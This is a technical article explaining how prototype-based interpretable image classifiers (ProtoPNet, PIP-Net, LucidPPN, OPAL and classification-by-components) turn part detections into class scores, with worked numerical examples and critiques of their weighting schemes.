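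$$\frac{e^{(q_i+\eta_i)/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{(q_l+\eta_l)/\tau}}.$$

The random noise $\eta_i$ can change which prototype gets the largest share in a slot, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are. Without the noise and at a temperature of 1, the calculation is ordinary softmax, and a slot with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 gives the first prototype a share of 0.67. At a temperature of 0.1, that share rises to 0.99995. The slot's score is the average of the prototypes' detection scores, weighted by these shares, and the head multiplies slot scores by class weights as before. Once the shares have settled, slots of two different classes can use the same prototype.

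In both networks, the final layer is still a weighted sum with ProtoPNet's charge on cross-class weights, according to the comparison of designs by Saralajew and colleagues. Sharing does change how a reader has to use the sheet. If a beak counts in favor of two species, its large contribution to the winner may have had nothing to do with the winner's lead over the other. The lead is

$$v_a-v_b=\sum_j\,(w_{a,j}-w_{b,j})\,s_j,$$

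so a part separates two classes only to the extent that their weights for it differ. A beak with a score of 0.9 and a weight of 10 for both species adds 9 points to each and nothing to the gap.

### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

PIP-Net does not assign parts to classes in advance, so any class can use any part. Training sets all the weights, but none may be negative, so a detected part can only raise a class's score, and most should be exactly 0. Nauta and colleagues report that more than 99% of the weights are 0. With 768 parts and 200 species, this leaves fewer than 1,536 nonzero weights, or an average of under eight per species. In one of their examples, the explanation for the correct class consists of three parts.

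Suppose the head receives detection scores of 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1 for six parts, and a class gives the first part a weight of 5, the fifth a weight of 10 and the others 0. The score for that class is then $0.9\times5+0.8\times10=12.5$. The sixth part has the highest detection score, but it adds nothing to the class score because its weight is 0.

When PIP-Net classifies a new photograph, it uses these totals without applying softmax. Softmax probabilities must add up to 1, so they would be divided among the known classes even if the photograph showed none of them. The raw totals can all be near 0, in which case the network abstains, and two of them can be high if the photograph shows both a cat and a dog.

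Training needs probabilities, and these depend on the scale of the weights. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, softmax turns class totals of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 into probabilities of 0.26, 0.45 and 0.29. If all the weights were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 0.005, 0.98 and 0.01. The network could therefore become more confident by increasing its weights, without getting better at detecting parts. To counter this, PIP-Net applies the function $\log(o_k^2+1)$ to each class total $o_k$ before softmax. The function rises by 0.92 when a total goes from 1 to 2 but only by 0.19 when it goes from 10 to 11. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* says the function is meant to encourage sparsity, because once weights are large, training gains more from decreasing them than from increasing them.

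The formula has a side effect that helps in judging PIP-Net's weights. The exponential in softmax undoes the logarithm, so the training probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{o_k^2+1}{\sum_j\,(o_j^2+1)}.$$

Even if the other 199 species all score 0, the correct one needs a total of 14.1 to reach a probability of 0.5, and 42.3 to reach 0.9. With ordinary softmax, a total of 7.5 would be enough for 0.9. Since no detection score exceeds 1, a species with a handful of parts can reach such totals only with large weights. The logarithm reduces the benefit of inflating the total further, but it also raises the total that a confident prediction requires.

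*PiPViT* (2025), which adapts PIP-Net to images of the retina, replaces the square with a higher power to give strongly detected parts more influence and weak ones less. With a fourth power, a total of 3 becomes 81 instead of 9, and a total of 0.5 becomes 0.06 instead of 0.25. But the model applies the power after adding up the weighted part scores for each class, so a weak detection with a large weight can still count as much as a strong detection with a small one.

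### Sums with fixed weights

Two later networks have no learned weights in the head. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, give every class the same number $K$ of parts in the same order, for example head first and belly second. A separate part-finding network provides the outlines during training. One branch of LucidPPN receives a gray version of the photograph and scores shape and texture, while another receives only coarse color information. The network multiplies the two scores at each location, keeps the highest product for each part and averages over the class's parts:

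$$\hat y_c=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{c,k}.$$

A head with the right shape (0.9) and the wrong color (0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if both scores come from the same location. The class score always lies between 0 and 1. Pach and colleagues consider it an advantage that users can study a class without analyzing the final layer's connections.

OPAL, whose prototypes are fixed axes with $m$ for each class, ends up with nearly the same rule by a geometric route. Let $s$ be the vector of its detection scores and $z=s/\|s\|$ the normalized version. Carretero and colleagues represent each class by an anchor $a_c$, a vector with the entry $1/\sqrt m$ on the class's own axes and 0 on all the others. The anchor has length 1, and the logit is the negative distance $-\|z-a_c\|$. Because both vectors have length 1,

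$$\|z-a_c\|^2=\|z\|^2+\|a_c\|^2-2\,z\cdot a_c=2-2\,z\cdot a_c.$$

The smallest distance therefore belongs to the class with the largest product $z\cdot a_c$. Writing out that product gives

$$z\cdot a_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j\ \text{of class}\ c} z_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt m\,\|s\|}\sum_{j\ \text{of class}\ c}s_j.$$

The factor in front of the last sum is the same for all classes, so OPAL ranks them by the sum of their own part scores. ProtoPNet ranks classes the same way when it uses its starting weights, which OPAL never refits.

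Carretero and colleagues prove that if the class's portion of $z$ has a fixed length, its dot product with the anchor, $z\cdot a_c$, is largest when all $m$ parts score equally. With five parts, it drops to 45% of that maximum when only one part has a nonzero score. Training therefore favors even scores, but a class with uneven scores can still win on a given photograph. For example, a class with one part at 0.9 and four near 0 has a sum of about 0.9, which is higher than the 0.85 of a class whose five parts all score 0.17.

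The softmax probabilities computed from OPAL's logits are also poor measures of confidence, because the logits can only lie between $-\sqrt2$ and 0. With 200 classes, even a perfect match with one anchor gives that class a probability of only about 2% under the published formula. This doesn't affect how the classes are ranked.

Fixing the weights makes the head easier to read, but differences in how informative the parts are then affect the detection scores. In LucidPPN, training pushes every part of the correct class toward a score of 1 and every part of every other class toward 0. Suppose two equally common species have identical bellies. The first species' belly part is then compared with the same kind of patch in images of both species, but its target is 1 for the first species and 0 for the second. Considering only these two species, the penalty is lowest at a score of 0.5, even when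 the belly is perfectly visible. A reader therefore can't tell from the score whether a part is half-visible or uninformative.

### Can a weak match outvote the best one?

Saralajew and colleagues object to heads whose learned weights have no upper limit. They show that in most of these networks, such a head is a radial basis function (RBF) network, a classifier that sums weighted similarities to learned center points. Researchers have rarely used RBF networks for interpretable machine learning, which Saralajew and colleagues attribute to the weights. Without a limit, a reader can't tell whether a weight or a class score is high. A large weight can also make a poor match add more to the score than a good one. In older prototype methods, the nearest prototype determines the class, so "it looks most like this one" is a complete explanation. In a weighted sum, the most similar prototype may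 have little effect on the outcome.

Their evidence comes from a PIP-Net trained on CUB. The average weight is 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. Box plots show similar disparities across other species. They also trace individual errors. PIP-Net classified a photograph of a fish crow as a common raven, although the best match was a feather part that correctly pointed to the crow. A less similar part, the hooked beak of a raven, had a higher weight and prevailed. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

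| Part | Detection score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feathers (for the crow) | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Hooked beak (for the raven) | 0.5 | 16 | 8.0 |

In another photograph, PIP-Net confused two red birds, the scarlet tanager and the summer tanager. Their heads have similar colors, and the network used one part for both but gave it more weight for the scarlet tanager. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the error to the forced sparsity, which made the classification depend on the shared head part when it should have depended on the color of the wings.

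These examples show that a weak match can count for more than a strong one, but they are less convincing as proof that PIP-Net treats classes unequally. No part score in PIP-Net exceeds 1, so a part's weight is the most points it can add, and a class's maximum total is the sum of its weights. If the blue jay had three parts and the green jay five, average weights of 14.1 and 8.7 would give almost the same maximum totals, 42.3 and 43.5. PIP-Net's training formula pushes totals toward about this size whatever the number of parts, so species with fewer parts should end up with larger weights. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish this harmless explanation from the one that Saralajew and colleagues propose.

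A weaker match can win for good reason. Many black birds have similar feathers, but few have a raven's beak, so an ornithologist might reasonably give more weight to a partial view of the beak than to a clear view of the feathers. The prediction was wrong in the crow's case, but every classifier makes errors, and a few selected examples can't establish how often large weights cause them. Finding out would require counting how often the best match loses, in both correct and incorrect predictions.

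As a remedy, Saralajew and colleagues propose making each class's weights behave like probabilities that add up to 1, which puts all classes on one scale. They expect that the two tanagers would then probably have tied. But a class's weights can still be as unequal as 0.8 and 0.1, and a match of 0.5 with the first weight would add more to the score than a match of 0.9 with the second.

### Reading contributions instead of weights

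One defense of the weighted sum is that readers can interpret each part's contribution, its weight times its score, instead of the weight alone. These contributions add up exactly to the class score. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on classifying chest X-rays, describes PIP-Net's explanations in this way. *Beyond $L_2$* likewise notes that the parts with a nonzero weight for the predicted class give its exact score, since all other weights are 0. In the invented crow example, a reader could spot the problem from the sheet, which would show that the raven won by 8.0 to 7.2 and that its points came from a mediocre match with a heavy weight.

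People can read the weighted sum if they see each part's contribution, which is its weight multiplied by its score. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) instead describes a PIP-Net explanation as the set of parts whose weight for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 3, a part with a weight of 16 and a score of 0.01 would be included despite contributing almost nothing. Five parts with weights just under 3 and scores near 1 would be left out, though together they could add nearly 15 points. Selecting parts by contribution would avoid both problems.

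An exact score for the predicted class does not explain why the other classes lost. A reader also needs the other classes' score sheets, or a guarantee that none of them could have scored higher. *Beyond $L_2$* tries to provide such guarantees with as few listed matches as possible. PIP-Net's softmax helps because it makes the part scores in each patch sum to 1, so an unlisted part can score at most what the listed parts leave over. But max pooling keeps each part's highest score across the grid's 784 patches, so the limit on an unlisted part is the largest remainder in any patch. If the explanation gives no scores for even one patch, an unlisted part could score up to 1.

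The contributions also depend on how training happened to set the weights. Suppose that a species' beak and the stripe above its eye have equal detection scores in every training photograph. Only the sum of their weights then affects the logits, so weights of 4 for the beak and 12 for the stripe fit the training data exactly as well as 8 for each. ProtoPNet's refit does not favor either division if both parts belong to the species, because it does not penalize own-class weights, and PIP-Net's logarithm depends only on the total. Weights that add up to 1 can be divided just as arbitrarily. If a twig hides the beak in a new photograph and the stripe scores 1, the first network gives the species 12 points for the stripe and the second gives it 8. Although both networks' contributions are computed exactly, a reader cannot tell from them that the training photographs contained no evidence for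 one division over the other.

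## How does classification-by-components compute a class probability?

The classification-by-components network of 2019 gives each class a number between 0 and 1, whereas most weighted sums give each class a logit, which has no fixed scale. For each class, the network learns which components should be present, which should be absent, and which do not matter. The number measures how well the components found in a photograph match this plan. Saralajew and colleagues derive it from a probability model with five variables.

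### Five variables and a tree

| Variable | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Class $c$ | The class whose plan the network is checking | $P(c)$ |
| Component $k$ | One of the $K$ learned components | $P(k)$ |
| Importance $I$ | Component $k$ matters for class $c$ | $P(I\mid k,c)$ |
| Requiredness $R$ | Class $c$ requires component $k$ to be present, not absent | $P(R\mid k,c)$ |
| Detection $D$ | The network finds component $k$ in the image $x$ | $P(D\mid k,x)$ |

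The last three variables are either true or false, and a bar marks the opposite event, so $\overline D$ means that the network does not find the component. Training sets the probabilities of importance and requiredness, which then stay the same for every photograph. Only the detection probability, written $d_k$, depends on the photograph. It comes from the previous stage of the network.

A probability tree draws a chain of random events as branches, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. The tree for one class first splits into the components. At each component, it splits according to whether the component matters for the class. If it does, the tree splits again by whether the class requires the component's presence or its absence, and finally by whether the network finds the component. This gives four paths for a component that matters:

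- The class requires the component and the network finds it ($R$, $D$): agreement.
- The class requires its absence and the network does not find it ($\overline R$, $\overline D$): agreement.
- The class requires the component but the network does not find it ($R$, $\overline D$): disagreement.
- The class requires its absence but the network finds it ($\overline R$, $D$): disagreement.

Multiplying importance by requiredness gives three numbers for each pair of class and component, one for each kind of reasoning:

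$$r^+_{c,k}=P(I,R\mid k,c),\qquad r^-_{c,k}=P(I,\overline R\mid k,c),\qquad r^0_{c,k}=P(\overline I\mid k,c).$$

The positive weight $r^+$ is the probability that the component matters and should be present. The negative weight $r^-$ is the probability that it matters and should be absent, and the indefinite weight $r^0$ is the probability that it does not matter. The three add up to 1. Because the negative weight is a probability, it is never below zero, unlike the −0.5 weight in ProtoPNet. It raises a class's probability when the component is missing.

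Saralajew and colleagues believe they were the first to explicitly model that a part can be optional. With only two kinds of reasoning, $r^-$ would have to equal $1-r^+$, and every component would count for every class. They relate the third kind to the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, in which some belief can stay uncommitted rather than be split between a claim and its opposite.

### From the tree to the formula

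The class probability $p_c$ is the probability of agreement, $A$, given that the component matters. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$p_c(x)=P(A\mid I,x,c)=\frac{P(A,I\mid x,c)}{P(I\mid c)}.$$

The numerator adds up the two agreement paths over all components, and the denominator adds up every path on which the component matters:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_k P(k)\,\big[\,r^+_{c,k}\,d_k+r^-_{c,k}\,(1-d_k)\,\big]}{\sum_k P(k)\,\big[\,r^+_{c,k}+r^-_{c,k}\,\big]}.$$

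Saralajew and colleagues give every component the same prior probability, $P(k)=1/K$, which cancels:

$$p_c(x)=\frac{\sum_k \big[\,r^+_{c,k}\,d_k+r^-_{c,k}\,(1-d_k)\,\big]}{\sum_k \big[\,r^+_{c,k}+r^-_{c,k}\,\big]}.$$

The network multiplies detections by positive weights and non-detections by negative weights, adds the products and divides the sum by the class's total importance. If we draw one component at random, with chances proportional to its importance for the class, $p_c$ is the probability that this component is present or absent as the class requires. Because of the division, only the proportions among a class's weights matter, not their size, which later turned out to be a flaw.

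The example below uses three components, two handwritten digits and invented weights. Suppose the network finds a bar with probability 0.9, a loop with probability 0.1 and a serif with probability 0.5.

| Component | $d_k$ | "1": $r^+$ | "1": $r^-$ | "1": agreement | "8": $r^+$ | "8": $r^-$ | "8": agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loop | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.08 |
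| Serif | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The total importance is 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the class "1" and 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 for the class "8". The class probabilities are therefore

$$p_1=\frac{1.63}{1.9}=0.86,\qquad p_8=\frac{0.18}{1.0}=0.18.$$

The missing loop contributes almost as much to the "1" as the bar does. The serif has equal positive and negative weights for the "1", so it contributes 0.1 whether or not the network detects it. Because it also adds 0.2 to the total importance, it pulls the class probability toward one half. If the serif had an indefinite weight of 1, the class probability would be 1.53/1.7 = 0.90. With the weights in the table, even a perfect "1", with detection probabilities of 1 for the bar and 0 for the loop, gets only 1.8/1.9 = 0.95. A class probability can reach 1 only if each component that matters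 to the class is either purely positive or purely negative.

Since $d_k$ appears in the formula only to the first power, the rule is still a weighted sum, with a constant added. For the "1" it can be rewritten as

$$p_1=0.47+0.47\,d_{\text{bar}}-0.42\,d_{\text{loop}}+0\cdot d_{\text{serif}}.$$

The constant is the class probability of an image in which the network detects nothing. It is 0.47 for the "1" and 0.1 for the "8", so this network would classify a blank image as a "1". Saralajew and colleagues describe their contribution as a probabilistic constraint on the last two layers of an ordinary network. In the rewritten formula, this constraint limits the possible weights and constants and gives each of them a meaning in terms of the tree.

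The variables in a trained network may not have those meanings. In a published review, an anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that defining a variable for a purpose does not ensure that it serves that purpose in a complicated model. This objection is sound for the detections. The formula fixes how a detection changes the class probability, but if the backbone responds to something other than a loop, the weight attached to "loop" applies to that other thing.

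### Probabilities that do not add up to one

The two class probabilities in the example add up to 1.04 because each class has its own part of the tree, and $p_c$ is a probability within that part. It is the probability of agreement with the plan for class $c$, not the probability that the image belongs to class $c$. The tree contains a prior probability $P(c)$ for each class, but it drops out because the formula takes the class as given.

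One class probability can therefore rise without another falling. A digit written halfway between a 4 and a 9 can agree well with both plans. For this reason, Saralajew and colleagues call the list of results a possibility vector, and they provide a separate conversion for users who need ordinary class probabilities. They also report promising early results in using the unconverted list to recognize images that belong to none of the classes. However, as the "1" in the example suggests, a class that depends on the absence of certain parts can score fairly well on an image that contains none of them, which may complicate this use.

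Training has to make the classes compete, since the formula does not. The loss compares the correct class $y$ with whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability:

$$\ell(x,y)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_{c\ne y}p_c(x)-p_y(x)+\beta\Big\}.$$

The margin $\beta$ is the lead the correct class should have. Saralajew and colleagues set it to 0.3 for the digits. If the example image is a "1" and the "8" is its closest rival, the lead is 0.68 and the loss is 0. If the network also gave the "7" a probability of 0.7, the lead would shrink to 0.16 and the loss would be 0.14. Training would then raise the probability of the "1" and lower that of the "7", but leave the "8" alone. Training adjusts the backbone, the components and all the weights together, whereas ProtoPNet trains its parts and its final weights in separate stages.

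A second NeurIPS reviewer asked why the network does not use the more common log-likelihood loss. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that the negative logarithm of $p_y$ alone would be at its minimum if the network gave every class a probability of 1 for every image, because the loss would not include the wrong classes. Softmax normally prevents this by making the probabilities add up to 1. The margin loss prevents it by comparing two classes directly, but it stops improving the network once the lead reaches $\beta$. It does not train the network to be right 86% of the time when it outputs 0.86, so the class probability is not necessarily a rate of correct answers.

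### Nine components for ten digits

The first experiment on MNIST used full-size components and a small backbone with four convolutional layers. With ten components, training nearly always gave each class a strong positive weight for the component that resembled its digit and indefinite weights for the rest, so the network acted as a nearest-prototype classifier.

Saralajew and colleagues then allowed the network only nine components, to test whether it could use negative reasoning when it had to. Every digit except the 1 again got its own component. The plan for the 1 has weak positive weights for four components and depends mostly on a negative weight for the component that looks like an 8. They find this sensible because an 8 is all curves and takes the most white pixels, whereas a 1 has no curves and takes the fewest. The networks with nine and ten components both classified about 99.32%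 of the test digits correctly, averaged over three runs.

The experiment shows that training can find a negative rule without anyone specifying it. But "does not look like an 8", taken literally, cannot be the whole rule, since a 7 does not look like an 8 either. If the class "1" depended only on the absence of this component, its class probability would be $1-d$, where $d$ is the component's detection probability. For the correct class to lead by 0.3 on an image of a 7, $d$ would have to be at least 0.3 for that image, and the same goes for every other digit except the 1. The component would therefore have to respond partly to anything with more ink or more curves than a 1. The weak positive weights relax this requirement somewhat, but the component probably detects more than the picture of an 8 suggests.

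The accuracy also depends heavily on the backbone. For their 2025 paper, Saralajew and colleagues retrained the 2019 model on MNIST without a backbone, so that it compared raw pixels. With 20 components and two plans per class, it reached 81.8% accuracy. Many of its components were redundant, and it made little use of the second plan.

All three NeurIPS reviewers had doubts about the components. One had expected generic parts after reading the introduction, but the components shown looked like whole training examples. Another suspected that the model merely clusters the data and assigns each image to the closest center, which would work when there are only a few classes. The third asked why the number of components was so close to the number of classes. The paper's result with ten full-size components supports the second reviewer's suspicion for components of that size. Saralajew and colleagues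 consider the same result a strength, because the network learned a well-understood principle without an extra loss term to encourage it. Either way, this experiment is weak evidence that the network breaks objects down into parts.

The experiment with patch components comes closer to that goal. All ten digits shared its eight patches, so no class could have its own prototype. Saralajew and colleagues chose the number eight with four quarter circles and four straight lines in mind. Each class also had two plans, which could represent two ways of writing a 7, for example, and the network used the plan that better matched the image. The accuracy was 97.33%, which means about four times as many errors as with full-size components. Using parts doesn't explain all of that difference, since the backbone in this experiment had only two layers instead of four.

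### Maps of agreement and disagreement

The patch networks apply the formula at every position of their grid, and there the four paths of the tree divide a class's total importance into four amounts. For the "1" in the earlier example, which has no grid, the division looks like this:

| Component | Present as required | Missing but required | Absent as required | Present but unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
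| Bar | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Serif | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two agreement columns (present as required, absent as required) add up to the class probability of 0.86, apart from rounding. The other two columns add up to 0.14, the evidence against the class.

Saralajew and colleagues turn each column into two kinds of picture. The first is a heatmap, which adds up the amounts for all components at each position and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The second draws the component patches on a black background, each as bright as its amount, so that they combine into a shape. If the detections come from a real image, the pictures show which places in it count for or against a class. If the detections are instead set to the ideal values for a class, the pictures show the plan itself. Class activation maps, a common kind of saliency map, show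 where the evidence for a class lies. The maps from this network can also show evidence against the class, and separate what the network detected from what it missed.

The paper uses these maps to explain how a barely visible change to an image of a 4 misled both patch networks. The network with learned position weights had given the original image a probability of 1 for the class "4". Only one detection changed, near the top of the digit. It appeared on two maps, as an unwanted stroke for the "4" and as a required stroke for the "9", and that stroke is the main difference between the two plans.

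The network with equal position weights failed differently. It had given the original 4 a probability of only about 0.8, because few handwritten digits match a plan everywhere. Other classes had fairly high probabilities, since two digits often overlap at around half of the positions. In this case, the change added faint noise across the background, which reduced the contrast. The maps for the "4" no longer clearly showed the upper part of the digit, and they showed possible unwanted strokes at the top and bottom.

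These explanations are more specific than a saliency map, and the first one identifies a weakness in the plans that a designer could try to fix. However, they cover only one image and start from the detections, without explaining what caused them. The maps show that the second network responded to faint noise as if it might be a stroke, but the cause is in the backbone. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that both networks depend on features that are easily disrupted by background changes. One NeurIPS reviewer found this part of the paper too long and complex to follow and thought that an interpretable model should not need such an elaborate explanation.

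### The test on ImageNet

To test the method on natural photographs, Saralajew and colleagues kept a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet fixed and learned only the 5,000 components and the weights. Each component's positive weight $r^+$ started between 0.75 and 1 for the class whose image the component started from, and between 0 and 0.25 for every other class. The negative weight started at $r^+(1-r^+)$, which is at most 0.19 in these ranges. They used a margin of 0.1 and did not tune the settings or add altered copies of the training images.

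The correct class was among the network's five highest for 82.4% of the validation images. Saralajew and colleagues compare this with 82.8% for AlexNet, a deep network from 2012. For speed, they compare their network with a ResNet-50 that had its usual head, and theirs processed 371 images per second to the ResNet-50's 369. Comparing accuracy with the ordinary ResNet-50 would also have been more informative, because both networks would have had the same backbone and any difference would have come from the components and the rule. In the comparison with AlexNet, a much better backbone could hide a weaker rule. Each component consists of 8,192 numbers, so together the components hold about 41 million, more than the whole of ResNet-50.

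Surprisingly, most of the large learned weights were negative. On average, a class had a positive weight above 0.75 for only 5.2 components, but a negative weight above 0.75 for 2,782. Since no negative weight started above 0.19, training must have produced this imbalance. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the network uses absent components for a rough categorization and present ones for fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

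The pictures show the ten components with the highest positive weights for the dalmatian, the giant panda and the trolleybus. Most of these look relevant to the class, but the formula limits their effect. With 2,782 negative weights above 0.75, the total importance of an average class is more than 2,000. A single component therefore changes the class probability by less than 0.0005, and all ten together change it by less than half a percentage point, even if they go from completely absent to completely present. That may be enough to decide between two classes with nearly identical plans, which would fit the idea of fine-tuning. But a lead as large as the margin of 0.1 has to come mostly from components that the pictures leave out.

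Some components support classes other than the ones they came from. One that started from a photograph of an English setter has the fifth-highest positive weight for the dalmatian, and it also supports the hyena and the snow leopard. Another is shared by the dalmatian and the giant panda, and a third by the trolleybus and the trolley car. These examples are better evidence for class-independent parts than the digit experiments, although a few chosen examples can't show how common such sharing is.

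The reviewer who had suspected clustering liked the pictures of ImageNet components but did not raise the paper's score, because the other reviewers' concerns seemed valid. That reviewer had also asked for versions of the network without one of the three kinds of reasoning. In 2025, Saralajew and colleagues published a comparison of the revised network with and without negative reasoning. The harshest reviewer had described the model as a wrapper around existing neural networks and wanted a comparison with other interpretable models, but accepted publication if the promised revisions were made. The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019) called the idea "novel and interesting" and recommended acceptance.

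## What was wrong with the first version, and what did the 2025 revision change?

The class probability in the 2019 network depends only on the proportions among a class's weights, so all of them can shrink together without changing any output. Take the handwritten "1" from the earlier example, whose plan mostly relies on the presence of a bar and the absence of a loop, and divide its positive and negative weights by 100:

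| Component | Old $r^+$ | Old $r^-$ | Old $r^0$ | New $r^+$ | New $r^-$ | New $r^0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Loop | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.992 |
| Serif | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The agreement falls from 1.63 to 0.0163 and the total importance from 1.9 to 0.019, so their ratio is still 0.86. Under the new plan, every component is more than 99% likely not to matter for a "1", yet the network gives the image the same class probability as before.

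In the 2025 revision, Saralajew and colleagues point out that their earlier design can produce a class probability of 1 from a plan with almost no stated importance, if the detections are perfect. They had meant to reserve that probability for cases where the model is certain of its reasoning. The 2019 formula gives the probability of agreement provided that the component matters, and this condition removes the overall level of importance from the result. The arithmetic is sound, but the raw weights shown to readers can be misleading. In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues printed positive weights such as 1.00 and 0.88 under the pictures of components for the dalmatian. A network with exactly the same outputs could have had 0.01 and 0.0088 there.

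### Why training settled on poor solutions

Saralajew and colleagues also blame the flaw for poor training. They argue that because many different sets of weights produce the best possible output, training can settle on many flawed solutions. It often ends in a bad local minimum, where no small adjustment helps even though much better solutions exist.

The 2019 network ended in such a minimum when they retrained it on MNIST without a backbone. It learned several identical copies of a 0 and no component for 4, 5, 8 or 9. Its plans for these four digits were almost the same, so it could do little more than guess among them. They measured an accuracy of about 70%, which is what a classifier would get by recognizing the other six digits perfectly and guessing among these four.

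The bad minima are real, but the proposed cause does not fully explain them. Two plans that differ only in scale give the same outputs and therefore the same training loss, so having many equivalent plans does not explain why training ends at a worse one. The revised network has a similar but harmless redundancy, because it computes its weights with softmax, and adding the same constant to all the softmax inputs leaves those weights unchanged.

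The formula suggests a more specific problem. If $T_c$ is the total importance for class $c$, a small increase in a positive weight changes the class probability at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial r^+_{c,k}}=\frac{d_k-p_c}{T_c}.$$

With the original weights for the "1", adding 0.001 to the bar's weight raises the class probability by about 0.00002. If those weights are first divided by 100, the same addition raises it by about 0.002. The effect of a training step therefore depends on the scale of the weights, which does not otherwise affect the network, and steps can easily be too small for one class and too large for another. No published experiment isolates this effect, so it remains a conjecture.

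### A prior for each class

In the 2019 tree, the prior $P(k)$ and the importance $P(I\mid k,c)$ are redundant because both control how much the network uses a component. Saralajew and colleagues in effect conceded this in 2019 by giving every component the same prior.

The revision replaces both the importance variable and $P(k)$ with a separate prior for each class, $b_{c,k}=P(k\mid c)$, which is the share of class $c$'s decision that depends on component $k$. Each class's shares add up to 1, and a component that does not matter has a share of 0. Deleting the importance variable alone would have removed the scaling problem, but every component, including the optional serif, would then have counted for every class. Making $P(k)$ trainable would not have been enough either, because all classes share it, and a component that matters for a "1" may be irrelevant for an "8".

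The requiredness $r_{c,k}=P(R\mid c,k)$, written without a superscript, keeps its meaning. It is 1 if the class requires the component to be present and 0 if it requires it to be absent. Each component now has only two paths of agreement, and adding them up gives

$$p_c(x)=\sum_k b_{c,k}\,\big[\,r_{c,k}\,d_k+(1-r_{c,k})(1-d_k)\,\big].$$

The formula has no denominator, because the priors already add up to 1. For the "1", the priors are the old importances divided by their total of 1.9:

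| Component | $d_k$ | Prior $b$ | Requiredness $r$ | Agreement | Prior × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.9 | 0.474 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| Loop | 0.1 | 0.421 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Serif | 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | | 1 | | | 0.86 |

The priors must now add up to 1, so they can no longer all be divided by 100. If every component has a requiredness of 0.5, the class probability is 0.5 for every image.

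In practice, the network learns two numbers per component for each class, one for presence and one for absence, and applies softmax to the whole list. With three components, this produces six weights that add up to 1. A component's positive weight is the product $b_{c,k}\,r_{c,k}$, and its negative weight is $b_{c,k}(1-r_{c,k})$. Learning these products directly avoids having to learn priors and requiredness separately and then multiply them.

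Saralajew and colleagues checked whether related classes end up with similar priors. In a network trained on CUB, they compared the priors of the black-footed albatross with those of three other birds using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They report 1.1 for the Laysan albatross, a close relative, and 5.1 and 4.4 for two species of auklet. The close relative has the lowest divergence, as hoped, but three comparisons are little evidence for a general pattern. The divergence also cannot exceed 1 in its usual units, so the published figures are presumably on a different scale.

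### The same functions, with fewer ways to write them

The conversion in the example works for any plan with some importance. Given the weights of the 2019 network, set

$$b_{c,k}=\frac{r^+_{c,k}+r^-_{c,k}}{\sum_j\,(r^+_{c,j}+r^-_{c,j})},\qquad r_{c,k}=\frac{r^+_{c,k}}{r^+_{c,k}+r^-_{c,k}}.$$

Substituting these into the new formula gives back the old one. (If a component has no importance, its prior is 0, so its requiredness can take any value.) Conversely, setting $r^+_{c,k}=b_{c,k}\,r_{c,k}$ and $r^-_{c,k}=b_{c,k}(1-r_{c,k})$ gives a valid plan for the 2019 network with a total importance of 1. So with the same detection probabilities, the two networks can compute the same class probabilities. The 2019 paper also rewrote its rule with normalized weights, which is close to the revision, but training still adjusted the unnormalized ones.

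The old rule could already express every decision that the revised rule can, so any gain in accuracy must come from training. The revision does make the priors easier for readers to interpret, because a prior of 0.474 now means exactly 47.4% of the decision for that class.

That meaning is still not entirely unique. In the example, the serif adds 0.05 to the class probability whether or not the network detects it, and another component could supply this constant instead. Changing the serif's prior to 0, the bar's prior to 0.579 and the bar's requiredness to 0.91 leaves the class probability the same for every image. Yet a reader would conclude from the first plan that the serif plays a small part, and from the second that it plays none. This ambiguity disappears when every requiredness is 0 or 1. Saralajew and colleagues expect training to favor such clear-cut plans because only these can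 reach a class probability of 1, but some of their trained networks had less clear-cut plans.

### An RBF network with limits on its weights

Collecting the terms that contain $d_k$ turns the revised rule into a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$p_c(x)=\sum_k\alpha_{c,k}\,d_k+\beta_c,\qquad \alpha_{c,k}=b_{c,k}(2r_{c,k}-1),\qquad \beta_c=\sum_k b_{c,k}(1-r_{c,k}).$$

For the "1", the coefficients and the constant are the same as under the 2019 rule, as they must be if the two rules are equivalent. If each detection probability is an exponential of the distance to a component, the classifier is an RBF network whose centers are the components.

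An ordinary RBF network can have any coefficients, but here their absolute values add up to at most 1 for each class, and the constant equals the total negative weight. A coefficient is therefore the largest change in the class probability that its component can cause. If the bar goes from certainly absent to certainly present, the probability of a "1" rises by 0.47, and the same coefficient would mean the same rise for an "8". Weights can't be compared across classes this way in PIP-Net, because their size is unlimited.

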